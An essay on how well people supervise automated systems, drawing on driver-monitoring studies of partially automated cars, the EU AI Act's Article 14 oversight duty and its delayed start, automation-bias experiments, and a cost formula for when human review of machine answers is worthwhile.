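Carmakers mostly try to detect inattention and interrupt it. In Mueller, Gershon and colleagues' *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car inferred attention from small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a gray icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two, then a continuous one. Finally the car slowed down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip (a "lockout").

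The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings went beyond the first stage. The alerts worked well by that measure, but between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage warnings became 26% more common per mile while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also spent more of the time around each warning looking away or doing something else.

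The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how little they had to do to pass the car's attention checks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that people trained to nudge the wheel every few seconds will do just that. Lockouts became less common over the month, but they didn't deter everyone. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and with only 14 drivers, one person has a big effect on the figures.

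Cameras that watch the driver come closer to measuring attention than sensors that detect a nudge of the wheel, but drivers can learn to satisfy them too. The San Antonio driver's quick glances at the road kept restarting the Ford's five-second count, which is why the NTSB wants cars to add up short glances away from the road. Gatollari's *Man Turns On Full Self-Driving In His Tesla* (2026) describes owners who cheat by putting pictures or doll heads in front of the cabin camera. Tesla says it may permanently disable Full Self-Driving for anyone who does this. Nobody knows how common the practice is, and a few videos are poor evidence of what most owners do.

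Annoyance is probably a more common problem. *Keep your eyes on the road* (Blaze Media, 2026) cites an IIHS survey of nearly 3,500 owners of Subarus with a driver-monitoring camera. About 87% used the camera on most or all trips, and about 70% wanted one in their next car, but some switched it off because of false alarms and frequent warnings. *Europe Requires Cameras in Cars To Monitor Drivers* (Tuccille, 2026) cites a British survey in which 54% of drivers had turned off at least one of five driver aids.

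That matters more now that the EU requires such systems. Since July 7, 2026, all newly registered cars and vans there must have one that warns distracted drivers. The rule sets out what the system must achieve and doesn't require a camera, though most manufacturers will probably use one. The system may not identify the driver.

The United States has no equivalent rule for partial automation, but IIHS rates manufacturers' safeguards. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024), a car needs to do the following for a good rating:

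- monitor both the driver's gaze and their hands;
- use several kinds of alert that escalate;
- involve the driver in automatic lane changes; and
- disable the automation if the seat belt is unfastened.

In that first round, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor. In its announcement, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, it criticized reminders that came too late or were too weak to rouse a driver.

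These studies measure where drivers look, what they do with their hands and how they respond to alerts. Researchers still don't know whether better monitoring prevents crashes in cars with partial automation, and the Tesla results are a reason not to assume that faster responses mean fewer crashes.

### What Article 14 requires

For AI systems outside cars, the main legal rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help the police. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of the risk of automation bias. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,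 training and authority.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27 and delayed them. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. Cars come under their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

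### Attention by law or by design

Critics of such rules argue that people can't give the attention the rules require. In 2022, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Worse, in his view, the policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift blame onto the people overseeing them.

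The experiments support much of the first point, especially for the duty concerning automation bias. Bahner's students were warned that the aid could fail, but 80% of those who had only that warning missed its first silent failure. Skitka's students made as many errors with the word "Verify" added to each instruction as without it. A provider who meets Article 14 with a paragraph in the manual and a notice on the screen would therefore probably change very little.

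Article 14 is mostly a duty on designers, who can give supervisors the raw data and keep part of the task in human hands. Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm in which some people steered by hand along a guidance line on the screen, while others watched an autopilot follow it. On the seventh trial, the line led the arm into a table. People who steered by hand handled this about as well as people working without automation, and much better than those with the autopilot, but they gave up some speed and accuracy on normal trials.

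Some partial automation in cars uses a similar idea, letting the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey measured intentions, and people who like to steer may choose those cars. De Winter and colleagues disagree about shared control. One thinks it would solve most of the problems of supervision, and another thinks it gives up too much of what automation could do. They agree that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and that handing over the whole task works better in simple ones.

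Green's criticism still applies to untested designs. A regulator could answer it by requiring providers to show in tests that typical users catch a given share of planted errors. Inspectors could then repeat the tests. Article 14 doesn't clearly require this, but the technical standards that will accompany the Act could.

### Removing the supervisor

If a supervisor adds little, it may be better not to have one. Whether that is true depends on how often the machine is wrong and what the supervisor does with its answers. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer catches, and r the share of right answers that the reviewer mistakenly rejects. If accepting a wrong answer is K times as bad as rejecting a right one, reviewing does more good than harm when:

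e × d × K > (1 − e) × r

The programmers who judged AI-written assertions caught 49% of the wrong ones and rejected 26% of the right ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, their review is worthwhile as long as missing an error is at least about five times as bad as rejecting a right answer. That ratio rises to 53 if one answer in a hundred is wrong, and to about 5,300 if one in 10,000 is. These figures ignore the reviewer's time and assume that reviewers stay as alert when errors become rarer, which the experiments suggest they don't. The case for a human check therefore weakens quickly as a machine improves, unless the remaining errors are catastrophic.

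Some results already favor the machine alone. The physicians in the skin-condition study would have scored higher by copying all of the machine's answers. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that the company's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a benchmark for human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its cars operate in selected cities with remote staff to help them. The study also compared the taxis with people driving ordinary cars, not with people supervising automated ones. Still, this evidence is far better than any produced for partial automation.

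Removing the supervisor makes sense only if the machine can handle its own failures, for example by stopping somewhere safe. An aircraft in flight can't just stop the way a dishwasher can. BlueCruise wouldn't have been safer with an empty driver's seat, because Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary cars at highway speeds. Uber's test car also relied on its operator for emergency braking.

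Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person does the task and the machine monitors, as with automatic emergency braking and brake override. A machine can monitor for years without its attention lapsing, and the driver stays in practice. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (2026) reports that front crash prevention has halved front-to-rear collisions.
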